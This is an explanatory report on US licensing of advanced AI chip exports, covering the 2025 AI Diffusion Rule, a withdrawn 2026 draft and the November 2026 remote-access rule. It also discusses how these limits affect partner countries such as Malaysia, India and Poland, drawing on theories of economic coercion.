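# How exclusion from advanced computing access affects partner countries and international research collaboration

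## Advanced chips, export licenses and the forms exclusion takes

The United States requires a government license for many exports of advanced computing chips, the processors used to train and run large artificial intelligence (AI) models. It introduced the requirement in October 2022 to limit what China's military and intelligence services could do with AI. Since then it has extended the licensing, with several reversals, to friendly countries, because Chinese firms can obtain chips sold there or use them remotely. A company in Malaysia or Brazil that wants to fill a data center with the newest processors may now need a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and applies export controls.

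### Why large AI models need so many chips

An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long series of mathematical operations. Numbers called weights determine how much each operation counts. Before training, the output is largely meaningless. Developers train the model by repeatedly feeding it large quantities of data, measuring the quality of its output and adjusting the weights. The largest models require far more arithmetic than any single processor can handle, so developers link thousands of chips into a cluster and divide the work among them. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded from this, in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), generally known as the AI Diffusion Rule, that a government that controls exports of the chips can influence where developers train the most advanced models.

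Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. The largest data center it knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, a widely used Nvidia processor. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* shows that developers also need chips for research and for running finished models, so a country that never trains a large model of its own may still want many chips.

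Analysts and lawyers measure this capacity differently. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses H100-equivalents, which divide the number of 8-bit operations a chip can theoretically perform per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. US law uses total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the operation. An H100 has a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The strictest class of control begins at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's, and at 1,600 for chips with high performance relative to their area.

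### Who supplies the chips, and how far US law reaches

American companies design nearly all advanced chips. In the last quarter of 2025, their chips made up 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stanford University figures in the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. Nvidia accounted for 67 percent, Google for 18 and Amazon for 11, while China's Huawei had a small but growing share.

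These firms mostly outsource manufacturing, above all to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes Nvidia's processors and, according to the website The Machine Behind AI, those of Google and Microsoft. Chip factories depend on machines from a few suppliers. According to the American Action Forum, the United States, Europe and Japan together account for 89 percent of the value of chipmaking equipment, and the United States alone accounts for 41 percent.

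The foreign direct product rule lets the United States control chips that never enter the country. An item made abroad can fall under US export law if the item itself, the factory that made it, or a piece of equipment essential to that factory is the direct product of certain American technology or software. Each version of the rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* has its own list of products and its own destinations or buyers. An early version for advanced chips covered only those bound for China or Macau. BIS has since extended it worldwide and kept that scope in November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

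In 2020, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to any firm that used US technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a case involving two German subsidiaries of Robert Bosch, which continued to supply sensors and automotive software to Huawei or its affiliates from plants that relied on US-origin equipment. Although the goods came from Germany, their sale required a US license, and BIS imposed a penalty of about $36 million in June 2026.

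An export license is permission to ship a controlled item to a given buyer or country. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the chip's performance, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. Exporters need a license to supply a company headquartered in China even if that company operates in a third country, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). US law continues to apply to a chip after it is sold, and covers both reexports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country.

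BIS reviews license applications with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and its rules state which review policy applies. Under a presumption of approval, applicants can expect a license unless officials find a reason to refuse, and under a presumption of denial they can expect a refusal unless officials find a reason to approve. Case-by-case review carries no presumption. The review policy can change even when the list of controlled goods does not. In January 2026, BIS moved some chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on conditions that included security and testing. A license exception allows shipments that meet stated conditions to go ahead without a license. Validated end users, which are data center operators BIS has approved in advance, can receive controlled chips without a license for each shipment.

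A license requirement is much less restrictive than a ban, but it means a foreign government decides whether the importing country can buy the chips.

### Owning, renting and being allotted computing power

A company, university or ministry can obtain computing power by buying chips and running them itself. Ownership gives the most control over who uses the machines, for what and for how long. It also requires capital, electricity and skilled staff, and export licensing affects this route most directly because the chips have to cross a border. Few organizations own chips on a large scale. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

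Most others rent chips in someone else's data center, possibly on another continent, and send their data and programs to it over a network. US export lawyers call this remote access. Even OpenAI, one of the largest AI developers, relies on capacity from other companies, in 2026 mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Renting can soften a limit on imports, because a firm in a country short of chips can use chips elsewhere. But the firm then depends on the provider and on what the provider's license permits. Since November 2026, US rules have required a license for chips bound for data centers that serve Chinese companies above a certain volume.

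Academic researchers can often also apply for time on a shared public computer owned by a government or a group of universities. They submit a description of their project, and a panel awards them a fixed number of processor hours. They pay little or nothing and have no say over the hardware. Export limits affect them indirectly, by restricting the chips that the computer's owner can buy.

The number of chips in a country is a poor measure of its computing sovereignty, meaning its ability to obtain and run the computing power it needs without another state's consent. An American cloud company may fill a data center in Malaysia with chips that Malaysian firms can rent but do not control. The November 2026 rule widens the gap between hosting chips and controlling them, because it requires a license for shipments to Malaysia but exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States.

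### Which countries count as partners

The controls target adversaries, above all China. The regulations list these adversaries mainly as Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Partners are countries that Washington does not treat as opponents but whose access to chips it has limited or proposed to limit. Some are treaty allies, such as Poland. Others are friendly states without a defense treaty, such as India and the United Arab Emirates. Commercial hubs such as Singapore and Malaysia matter because their ports, traders and data centers serve customers worldwide, including Chinese ones. A country can belong to more than one group. Thailand, for example, is a US treaty ally and also a place where Chinese companies use advanced chips.

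The AI Diffusion Rule exempted 18 foreign countries and territories but left out 19 of NATO's 32 members, so an alliance did not guarantee unrestricted access. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) named these NATO members and India as governments that might see the rule as coercion, though Washington considered it responsible security policy.

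The United States justifies limiting partners' access by the risk of diversion, in which someone passes controlled chips, or the use of them, to a buyer who could not lawfully obtain them. BIS has pointed to credible reports of Chinese companies buying controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries outside the controls. Companies can also use chips remotely without smuggling them. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026), a Reuters report, describes Chinese companies training their models in data centers in countries like Malaysia and Thailand. A license requirement for a whole country addresses this risk, but it also covers local buyers who have no Chinese customers.

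### Four forms of exclusion

The simplest form of exclusion is refusal, in which BIS turns down an application or the seller never applies because the rules presume denial. Since 2022 the United States has reserved refusal mostly for adversaries, but not exclusively. Cambodia, for example, belonged to Country Group D:5 until February 2026, when it moved to a less restricted group. Before the move, an application to send an advanced chip there faced the same presumption of denial as one for China.

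A quantity cap lets a country buy chips up to a ceiling. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped each second-tier country, meaning any country it neither exempted as a close ally nor barred as an adversary, at 790 million TPP through 2027. A single H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the cap equaled about 50,000 H100s, or one-thirtieth of the capacity of Colossus 2. Validated end users would have had separate, larger allowances. BIS never enforced the cap, so reactions to it were responses to an expected loss.

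Under conditional access, a buyer can get the chips only by meeting conditions other than payment. After the United Arab Emirates came under the license requirement in 2023, the Emirati technology company G42 gave up its holdings in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner in exchange for access to Nvidia chips. Whether this counts as exclusion is a matter of judgment. G42 received what it wanted, and according to the Carnegie Endowment, both Microsoft and the Biden administration regarded the deal as an important achievement, but a company unwilling to break with its Chinese partners would not have received the chips.

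Delay and uncertainty can keep buyers from getting chips even when no one has decided against them. The G42 negotiations took months. Miller & Chevalier report that BIS processed license applications more slowly on average in 2025 and the first half of 2026, amid staff turnover and a long government shutdown. The rules were also unsettled. In early March 2026, Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) revealed a draft that would have required US permission for virtually all exports of AI chips. Alper and Nellis's *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* (2026) added that officials were considering making large orders conditional on investment in American data centers or on security guarantees. Freifeld's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (2026) reported that the department withdrew the draft on March 13 without giving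 a reason. Anyone planning a data center abroad that month could not know which rules would apply when the chips were ready to ship.

Sellers can add to exclusion by being more careful than the law requires. In comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on the original 2022 controls, one respondent warned that companies unsure of the complex rules would "over-comply" and hold back lawful exports. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS disputed that only a few experts could follow the rules, but it simplified some of the calculations. This kind of exclusion produces no refused license applications, so license statistics would understate it.

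### Chronology

- October 2022: BIS requires licenses for exports of advanced chips, and of certain equipment for making them, to China.
- October 2023: BIS extends the chip controls to further countries, among them the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, mostly with a presumption of approval. The change takes effect in November 2023.
- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with compliance due from May 15.
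- May 2025: Two days before that date, the Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the rule and will replace it.
- March 2026: The Commerce Department withdraws its draft of a worldwide license requirement.
- November 2026: BIS formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It also requires licenses for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and for chips to data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese firms. These requirements take effect on November 19.

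## What the licensing rules of 2025 and 2026 allow each country

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let a second-tier country import about 50,000 H100s under license through 2027, and more through companies that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved. The Commerce Department later drafted and withdrew another scheme, which graded buyers by the size of their orders. The rule that BIS adopted in November 2026 sets no national limit. It requires licenses for shipments to five countries but exempts American buyers there. Other buyers' access depends on whether their applications are approved.

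### How the AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries

The rule required a license for the most powerful chips worldwide, with exceptions. The widest exception covered 18 countries and territories: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Norway and ten members of the European Union (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland). The Bureau of Industry and Security said it chose places whose governments had measures against diversion and whose firms were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the security interests of the United States and its allies.

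A company in one of these places could buy chips without a license if it signed a certification promising not to pass them on to companies based outside the group or rent those companies enough computing power to train the most advanced models. BIS required buyers to submit the certification only if their purchases reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. The exception depended on the buyer's headquarters as well as its location, so an Indian company's data center in Germany would not have qualified.

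BIS kept its presumption of denial for China and the other countries in Country Group D:5. All remaining countries, including Poland, Switzerland, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, fell into the second tier.

### What buyers in a second-tier country could have imported

A buyer would have needed no license for chips totaling up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, about 1,700 H100s, if it bought directly from the exporter and certified that it had not exceeded the limit. BIS described such quantities as "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models". The allowance would have suited universities and other buyers of modest clusters. Their purchases would not have counted toward the national cap, because BIS planned to count only the chips it licensed.

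Larger orders required a license, with a presumption of approval until the chips licensed for the country added up to 790 million TPP. After that, BIS would have refused further applications. The default cap was the same for every second-tier country, from Luxembourg to India. It limited the chips installed at any one time, so a country could replace those that failed or left the country. Companies would have found it hard to reserve part of the cap for later, because applicants had to submit a purchase order or a firm contract and a license would generally have lasted one year.

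BIS could raise the cap by up to 100 percent for a country whose government gave assurances that it would protect the chips. Applicants who wanted more than the cap allowed were to name the officials in their own government that the United States should negotiate with. Companies would therefore have had a reason to press their governments for an agreement.

The rule also restricted where companies could keep the unpublished weights of the most advanced models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Applications to send such weights to a second-tier country faced a presumption of denial, but companies based in the United States or the 18 exempt places could store them there under an exception if they met security conditions. An American company could thus have run a leading model from a data center in India, while an Indian company would have had little prospect of obtaining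 the weights. The rule placed no new limits on using a model over the internet.

### Two kinds of validated end user

Companies could escape the national cap by becoming validated end users, and the rule created two kinds.

National validated end users could come from any country outside Country Group D:5 and Macau. Each would have received a separate allowance in each country where BIS approved it, starting at 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 and rising every quarter to 5.06 billion TPP (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027. BIS chose these figures to stay about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected developers of the most advanced models to need.

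Chips sent to validated end users did not count toward the host country's cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gives the example of a company that uses up part of the cap by importing chips under ordinary licenses, then draws on its own allowance once it gains national validated end user status. Several of these companies could operate in one country, and by 2027 each could have held more than six times the country's default cap.

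Universal validated end users had to be based in the United States or one of the 18 exempt places. A single approval would have let them build data centers almost anywhere, but they could place no more than 25 percent of their total AI computing power in second-tier countries and no more than 7 percent in any one of them. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An American company with the equivalent of one million H100s could have installed 70,000 in Malaysia, which is more than the default cap for all unapproved buyers in Malaysia combined.

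The figure of 50,000 chips thus understates how much computing power a second-tier country could have hosted. The rule limited unapproved buyers much more tightly than it limited countries. But approval depended on BIS and three other departments, which would have examined an applicant's security and its dealings with governments and militaries in arms-embargoed countries. A country without an approved company of its own would have had to rely on foreign operators for any chips beyond the cap.

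### The limits converted into chips

The number of H100s a limit permits is the limit divided by the chip's TPP of 15,832. Newer chips have a higher TPP, so fewer of them fit within the same limit. The law firm Pillsbury describes a US semiconductor tariff that applies to two narrow bands of TPP, and gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of the chips covered. The upper band, 20,800 to 21,100, fits the MI325X, so the table uses its midpoint, 20,950, for that chip and rounds the results.

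| Limit | TPP | H100s | MI325X chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center's service to Chinese firms without a license, November 2026 rule | 12 million | 758 | 570 |
| License-free allowance per buyer per year, AI Diffusion Rule | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 1,280 |
| National validated end user, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 30,200 |
| Country cap through 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 37,700 |
| Country cap after doubling | 1.58 billion | 99,800 | 75,400 |
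| National validated end user, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 319,900 | 241,700 |

These quantities differ greatly in how quickly they would let a developer train an advanced model. At their theoretical speed, the 49,900 H100s allowed under the default cap would perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for the control on model weights, in about 12 days. Real training runs reach only part of that speed, and at one-third of it the job would take five weeks. A country that put all its licensed chips into one cluster could therefore have trained a model that BIS considered among the most advanced in January 2025. Also at one-third speed, a buyer with the license-free allowance of 1,700 H100s would need almost three years, and a Chinese customer renting 758 H100s would need more than six.

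### Whether a fixed cap shrinks over time

The country cap was to stay the same until the end of 2027 while chips and models kept improving, so whether it would have shrunk in effect depends on how it is measured.

A country that filled its cap with MI325X chips would have received about 12,000 fewer chips than if it had chosen H100s. With a chip three times as powerful as the H100, it would have received only 16,600 in total. The total number of operations per second would have stayed the same, because each chip would have done more work. Useful output might even have risen somewhat, since TPP does not measure improvements in memory speed or software.

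The country cap would have shrunk quickly relative to what leading developers use. BIS set the allowance for a national validated end user to increase eightfold between early 2025 and early 2027, based on the expected growth of the largest clusters. The country cap was 25 percent larger than one such company's allowance at the start, but would have been 16 percent of it by 2027. An eightfold increase in two years means a doubling every eight months, so negotiating a doubled cap would have delayed a country's relative decline by about eight months.

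Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading models grows fivefold a year, which suggests an even steeper decline. If that growth continued, a cluster that could train a leading model in three months at the beginning of 2025 would need more than six years to train a leading model of early 2027. The two measures differ partly because developers can also run their clusters for longer or use them more efficiently.

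The European Commission wants to support AI gigafactories, computing sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Even with H100s, one site would need twice the default cap in the AI Diffusion Rule, and with MI325X chips it would need 2.7 times the cap. The rule left 17 of the European Union's 27 members in the second tier, where the cap would have applied. A German company could have built such a site in Germany without a quantity limit. In Poland, the same number of H100s would have used up a doubled cap and left nothing for other licensed buyers. A Polish operator could have avoided this by becoming a national validated end user, whose allowance would have reached 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025.

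### The draft of February 2026

The Trump administration had promised to replace the AI Diffusion Rule with something simpler. In late February 2026, the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation". Bloomberg revealed that the draft would apply worldwide, which would have ended the near-complete freedom of the 18 exempt places. Its conditions depended mainly on the size of the order.

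Even orders of fewer than 1,000 chips could have needed a license, according to TrendForce, a market research firm summarizing Reuters reporting. Such orders could have been exempt if the chipmaker monitored the chips after export and the buyer ran software that kept them from being linked into large clusters. Foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed their government to give Washington assurances. Installations approaching 200,000 chips could have faced on-site inspections. The condition of security guarantees or investment in American data centers would have applied from 200,000 chips, Freifeld reported.

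For a second-tier country, these steps could have been more generous than the 2025 cap. One company with its government's backing might have obtained 100,000 chips, about as many H100s as the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a whole country after its cap was doubled. Reuters described the steps in numbers of chips. If the draft did too, each new generation of chips would have increased the computing power a buyer could obtain, whereas a cap measured in TPP holds it constant.

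Allies would have faced stricter terms than under the AI Diffusion Rule. A large French or Japanese order, which needed no license under that rule, could have required an agreement between governments. The investment condition would have favored countries with money to invest. The Commerce Department said in March that officials were discussing how to formalize the approach used in its chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both of which had agreed to invest in the United States.

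On March 13, the day of the withdrawal, a US official told Reuters that the withdrawn rule "was always a draft and remains a draft", and a former official attributed the withdrawal to disagreement within the administration over how to achieve AI supremacy while protecting national security. Since the draft never became law, it shows only which conditions officials were prepared to consider.

### The rule of November 2026

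The rule that finally replaced the AI Diffusion Rule came from a different part of the government. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. The new rule has two main parts, one about where chips go and one about whom they serve.

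The first part is the license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in these countries as the reason for choosing them. The Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Most other countries that the AI Diffusion Rule would have capped, including Poland, face no such requirement for now.

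The second part applies worldwide, including in allied countries. Exporters need a license for chips they know will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP (equal to 758 H100s) to companies based in China or another Country Group D:5 country. BIS reviews these applications case by case. Linked data centers that operate as a whole count as one. The rule also covers a data center that takes on such customers after the chips arrive. The recommender systems of online retailers and social media companies are exempt.

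This second part closed a route that had been lawful. BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in a Malaysian data center that it could not have bought. Operators that already provided such services above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or risk restrictions on future shipments. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of these earlier arrangements contestable.

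The rule also makes it harder for companies in the affected countries to have their own chips made. If BIS has not approved or authorized a chip designer, contract manufacturers must presume that certain advanced chips from that designer fall in the strictest control class. The November 2026 rule removes some of the ways to rebut this presumption when the designer is in a country that needs a license for AI chips. A start-up in Singapore could therefore have trouble both buying Nvidia's processors and having an alternative made.

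BIS expects governments to help with enforcement. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with measures such as import restrictions or a lower status in the US export control system. The rule took effect on the day it was published, but BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and may still revise it.

### American and local owners on the same soil

The exemption for American buyers covers any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, as long as the exporter files certain reports. If two companies, one owned from Texas and the other from Kuala Lumpur, planned identical data centers in Malaysia to serve the same local customers, the Texan company could order the processors without a country license. The Malaysian company would have to apply for a license, wait, and accept any conditions BIS attached, and BIS could refuse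 the application.

A Japanese or German company building on a third plot would be in the same position as the Malaysian one. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, companies from the 18 exempt places could have become universal validated end users alongside American firms, but the new exemption covers only American companies. It is also looser for them than the earlier status would have been, since BIS describes reporting duties but no counterpart to the limit of 7 percent of a company's computing power in any one country. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on other foreign investors, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

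One argument for the distinction is that US authorities can inspect and penalize an American parent company more easily than a foreign one. But because the exemption depends on where the parent is based, a local company with excellent security still has to apply for a license. Under the second part of the rule, American owners also need a license to provide Chinese firms with more than 12 million TPP.

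The total computing power in the five countries could therefore keep growing under the rule while the share that local companies own declines.

### Which limits ever applied

The country caps of 2025 restricted no shipments because BIS dropped the rule before exporters had to comply. BIS last updated its public dashboard, which showed how much of its cap each country had used, on January 15, 2025, the day the rule was published. The rule also created license exceptions that made exports easier. BIS let companies use some of these immediately, and the November 2026 rule keeps one of them, for chips that private companies need to develop, make or store chips.

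The license requirement of October 2023 covered Country Groups D:1 and D:4, which BIS uses for national security and missile technology concerns. These groups include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Buyers there have needed licenses for the most powerful chips since November 2023, though there is some doubt about whether they still needed them after May 2025.

The doubt comes from how BIS drafted the AI Diffusion Rule. For the most powerful chips, the rule replaced the 2023 list of countries with the worldwide requirement, and it kept the list only for a less powerful class. When BIS declined to enforce that requirement, it was unclear whether the old one had come back into force. Morrison Foerster writes that the November 2026 rule "restores" the earlier requirements, which implies that they had lapsed at least on paper. BIS, by contrast, describes the licenses for the five new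 countries as an addition to "current license requirements". In practice, Washington kept negotiating over chips for the Gulf states throughout the period.

A similar dispute arose over Chinese-owned companies outside China. BIS stated on May 31, 2026, that sales to them required a license wherever they operated. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that they might have been able to buy Nvidia's newest chips without a license for 18 months, but that Trump administration officials disagreed about whether the rules had allowed this.

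The November 2026 rule is the first country-wide license requirement for these chips that BIS has put into practice for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. By early December it had been in force for little more than two weeks. Earlier figures on chip imports, data centers or joint research can reflect how these countries responded to the prospect of limits, but not the effects of the limits themselves.

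## What theory predicts about partners who are refused or rationed

A government that might lose access to American chips can give the United States what it wants, or it can spend money to depend less on American approval. Political scientists and economists have studied both responses, mostly in trade and finance rather than computing. Their theories help explain when a partner will concede, when it will look for other suppliers, and why an announced limit can matter even if it never takes effect.

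### Dependence as a source of power

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that trade gives large states influence over smaller ones because a dominant state can arrange its trade so that an interruption hurts its partners more than itself. The economist Barry Eichengreen calls this the "influence effect". A seller with many customers can easily give one up, while that customer may have nowhere else to buy.

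Hirschman also devised a measure of how concentrated a country's trade is. Its modern form sums the squares of the suppliers' shares, so a single supplier gives 1 and two equal suppliers give 0.5. American designers have a 96 percent share of AI computing capacity, which gives a value of at least 0.92 if they are counted as one supplier.

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, extend the argument from pairs of countries to networks. For efficiency, businesses tend to route their payments, data or supplies through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information about the hub's users, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut them off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can use its position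 in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

Authority over a hub is of little use without institutions to exercise it. The United States has both for chips, since the foreign direct product rule extends its jurisdiction to foreign factories, and BIS collects reports and issues licenses. But Farrell and Newman studied financial messages and internet traffic, not chips. A bank cut off from a messaging network loses the service immediately, whereas a data center refused new chips keeps those it has. Export limits therefore hurt owners slowly, as they fall behind or need replacements. Limits can hurt companies that rent computing much sooner, because a provider can close an account in a day.

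Theorists disagree about how long such power lasts. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who developed the theory of interdependence in the 1970s, expected new hubs to emerge and reduce the imbalance. Farrell and Newman consider networks more durable, because a challenger has to persuade many users to move at once. But they accept that states that fear coercion will try to insulate themselves. They think American power is most at risk if allies defect, because allies control some of the hubs or could build alternatives. In the chip industry, allied hubs include Taiwan's factories and the European and Japanese makers of chipmaking machines.

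### Why allies concede more readily than adversaries

Drezner (1999) argues in *The Sanctions Paradox* that governments in a dispute consider future conflicts as well as the immediate cost of lost trade. A government that expects many more disputes with the country threatening it will be reluctant to concede, because a concession could weaken its position next time. Adversaries therefore threaten each other often and gain little. Allies seldom use economic threats against each other, but when they do, they obtain larger concessions.

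The United States pressed both Koreas to give up nuclear weapons programs, South Korea in the 1970s and North Korea in the 1990s. Refusal would have hurt the two countries about equally. South Korea, an ally, gave way, while North Korea held out until it was offered rewards. Drezner (1998) also tested the theory statistically in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* and found strong support for it.

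The theory suggests partners would concede a good deal to keep their access to chips. But India and the United Arab Emirates are neither formal allies nor enduring rivals of the United States, and analysts may be tempted to decide which category fits such countries after seeing how they behaved.

Limits on partners also resemble secondary sanctions, which penalize foreign companies for dealing with a third country, in this case China. Companies often comply because they value the American market more. But their governments may treat the measure as a violation of sovereignty, and the United States then faces a damaging dispute with its allies. In the 1990s, the Clinton administration agreed with the European Union not to apply a law targeting foreign companies that did business in Cuba.

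Whether Washington negotiates with companies or governments therefore matters. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) examines this choice. A company considers its own losses from meeting a demand, which may be much smaller than the demand's value to the country making it. A government is harder to win over, but it can influence domestic companies that the foreign power cannot reach. The AI Diffusion Rule combined the two approaches by dealing with companies as validated end users and seeking assurances from governments.

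Drezner (2003) points out in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that a country that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has reason to concede before they begin. Most successful coercion should therefore happen at the threat stage, before sanctions are imposed. By this reasoning, the country caps of 2025 could have won concessions even though BIS never enforced them.

### Why countries pay to depend less

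Besides conceding, countries can protect themselves in advance against a hegemon, a dominant state that controls inputs they need. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a situation in which governments first subsidize domestic alternatives or restrict the use of foreign inputs. The hegemon then threatens to withhold its inputs unless foreign companies or governments meet its demands. They comply if doing so leaves them better off than losing access, so the hegemon's power depends on how much worse off they would be without its inputs.

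Economies of scale increase this power. A payment system, the main example that Clayton and colleagues use, becomes more useful as more banks join it, so national alternatives stay small and inefficient. In the simplest version of the model, every government nevertheless abandons the hegemon's system and subsidizes its own. Each ignores the harm that leaving does to the remaining users, and every country ends up worse off than it would have been without coercion or insulation. The hegemon can avoid this outcome by binding itself to limits on coercion, for example through an international organization, so that other countries stay in its network.

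Such a complete break follows from the model's simplifying assumptions and is not a forecast. Clayton and colleagues estimate that American power relies on financial services and Chinese power on manufacturing, so their model applies to AI chips only by analogy.

One of their results suggests that a country can gain much security without breaking completely with the hegemon. A hegemon's power rises steeply as its share of supply approaches 100 percent, so it has far more power with 95 percent than with 85. A standard formula shows why. Losing suppliers that account for a share *s* of a buyer's spending on an input multiplies the buyer's cost of doing the same work by (1 − *s*)^(−1/(σ − 1)), where σ measures how easily one supplier's product can replace another's. With an assumed σ of 3, the cost is multiplied by 2.6 if the lost suppliers had an 85 percent share and by 4.5 if they had 95 percent.

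A country whose alternatives are good enough to attract 15 percent of its spending would thus face less than half the cost increase of a country whose alternatives attract 5 percent. The formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can meet the extra demand without raising prices, which is doubtful for AI chips. Clayton and colleagues conclude that countries could gain much of the security they want by diversifying a few key inputs, with little overall fragmentation.

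### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a country can insure itself against a cutoff by paying a yearly premium *c* for computing power that no foreign government can cut off. Without it, the country faces a probability *p* of a cutoff that year, which would cause a loss *L*. Paying the premium makes sense when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*.

All figures in this example are invented. A cutoff would cost the country $1 billion, and fully secure supply costs an extra $60 million a year, so secure supply is worth buying if the probability of a cutoff exceeds 6 percent a year. The country could instead spend $15 million a year on a modest backup, perhaps a domestic computer with less efficient chips, which would prevent $600 million of the loss.

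| Probability of a cutoff | Expected loss without protection | Net benefit of fully secure supply | Net benefit of backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20 million | −$40 million | −$3 million |
| 5% | $50 million | −$10 million | $15 million |
| 10% | $100 million | $40 million | $45 million |

At first the government puts the probability at 2 percent and buys no protection. Then the United States announces limits that will take effect in four months. No shipment has been stopped, but the government raises its estimate to 10 percent. At that probability both forms of protection are worth their price, though the backup is still the better value.

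Suppose the United States later withdraws the limits and the estimate falls to 5 percent, still above its original level because Washington has shown what it might do. A government that had not yet invested would no longer choose fully secure supply. But suppose another government has already built it, and $40 million of the $60 million annual cost goes to repaying construction loans. Shutting it down would save only $20 million a year, while keeping it prevents an expected loss of $50 million, so investment prompted by an announcement can outlast the policy.

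The government could also try to reduce the probability by making a concession. If a concession costs $30 million a year and lowers the probability from 10 to 2 percent, the net benefit is $50 million, slightly more than that of the backup. If the government doubts American promises and expects the probability to fall only to 7 percent, the concession only breaks even, and the backup is clearly better. Partners' choice between making concessions and insulating themselves therefore depends partly on whether they trust the United States to keep its promises.

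Real governments cannot observe these probabilities. In early 2025, *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, judged that the Trump administration would more likely than not keep and expand the AI Diffusion Rule. The administration dropped the rule in May. A cap would also usually cause a smaller loss than a complete cutoff, since it restricts growth and leaves existing chips in place.

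### The dispute over the 2025 caps

Supporters and critics of the AI Diffusion Rule disagreed largely about how easily partner countries, and China, could find substitutes for American chips.

Supporters expected the caps to reduce diversion to China by leaving fewer spare chips in circulation. CSIS describes the caps as an admission that the United States could not monitor every data center. The supporters' argument assumes that Chinese buyers who lost one source could not easily find another. Yet the caps for some 150 second-tier countries added up to about 7.5 million H100s, and few of those countries planned data centers large enough to use their share. A trader who failed in Malaysia could have tried a country with plenty of room under its cap. BIS would still have reviewed large orders there, but any diversion prevented that way would have been due to the review rather than the cap.

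*Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, by the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, preferred that the United States work with Japan and the Netherlands to restrict China's access to chipmaking machines, arguing that China would find these harder to replace than chips. Such controls slow Chinese production, but they do not stop a Chinese company from renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia.

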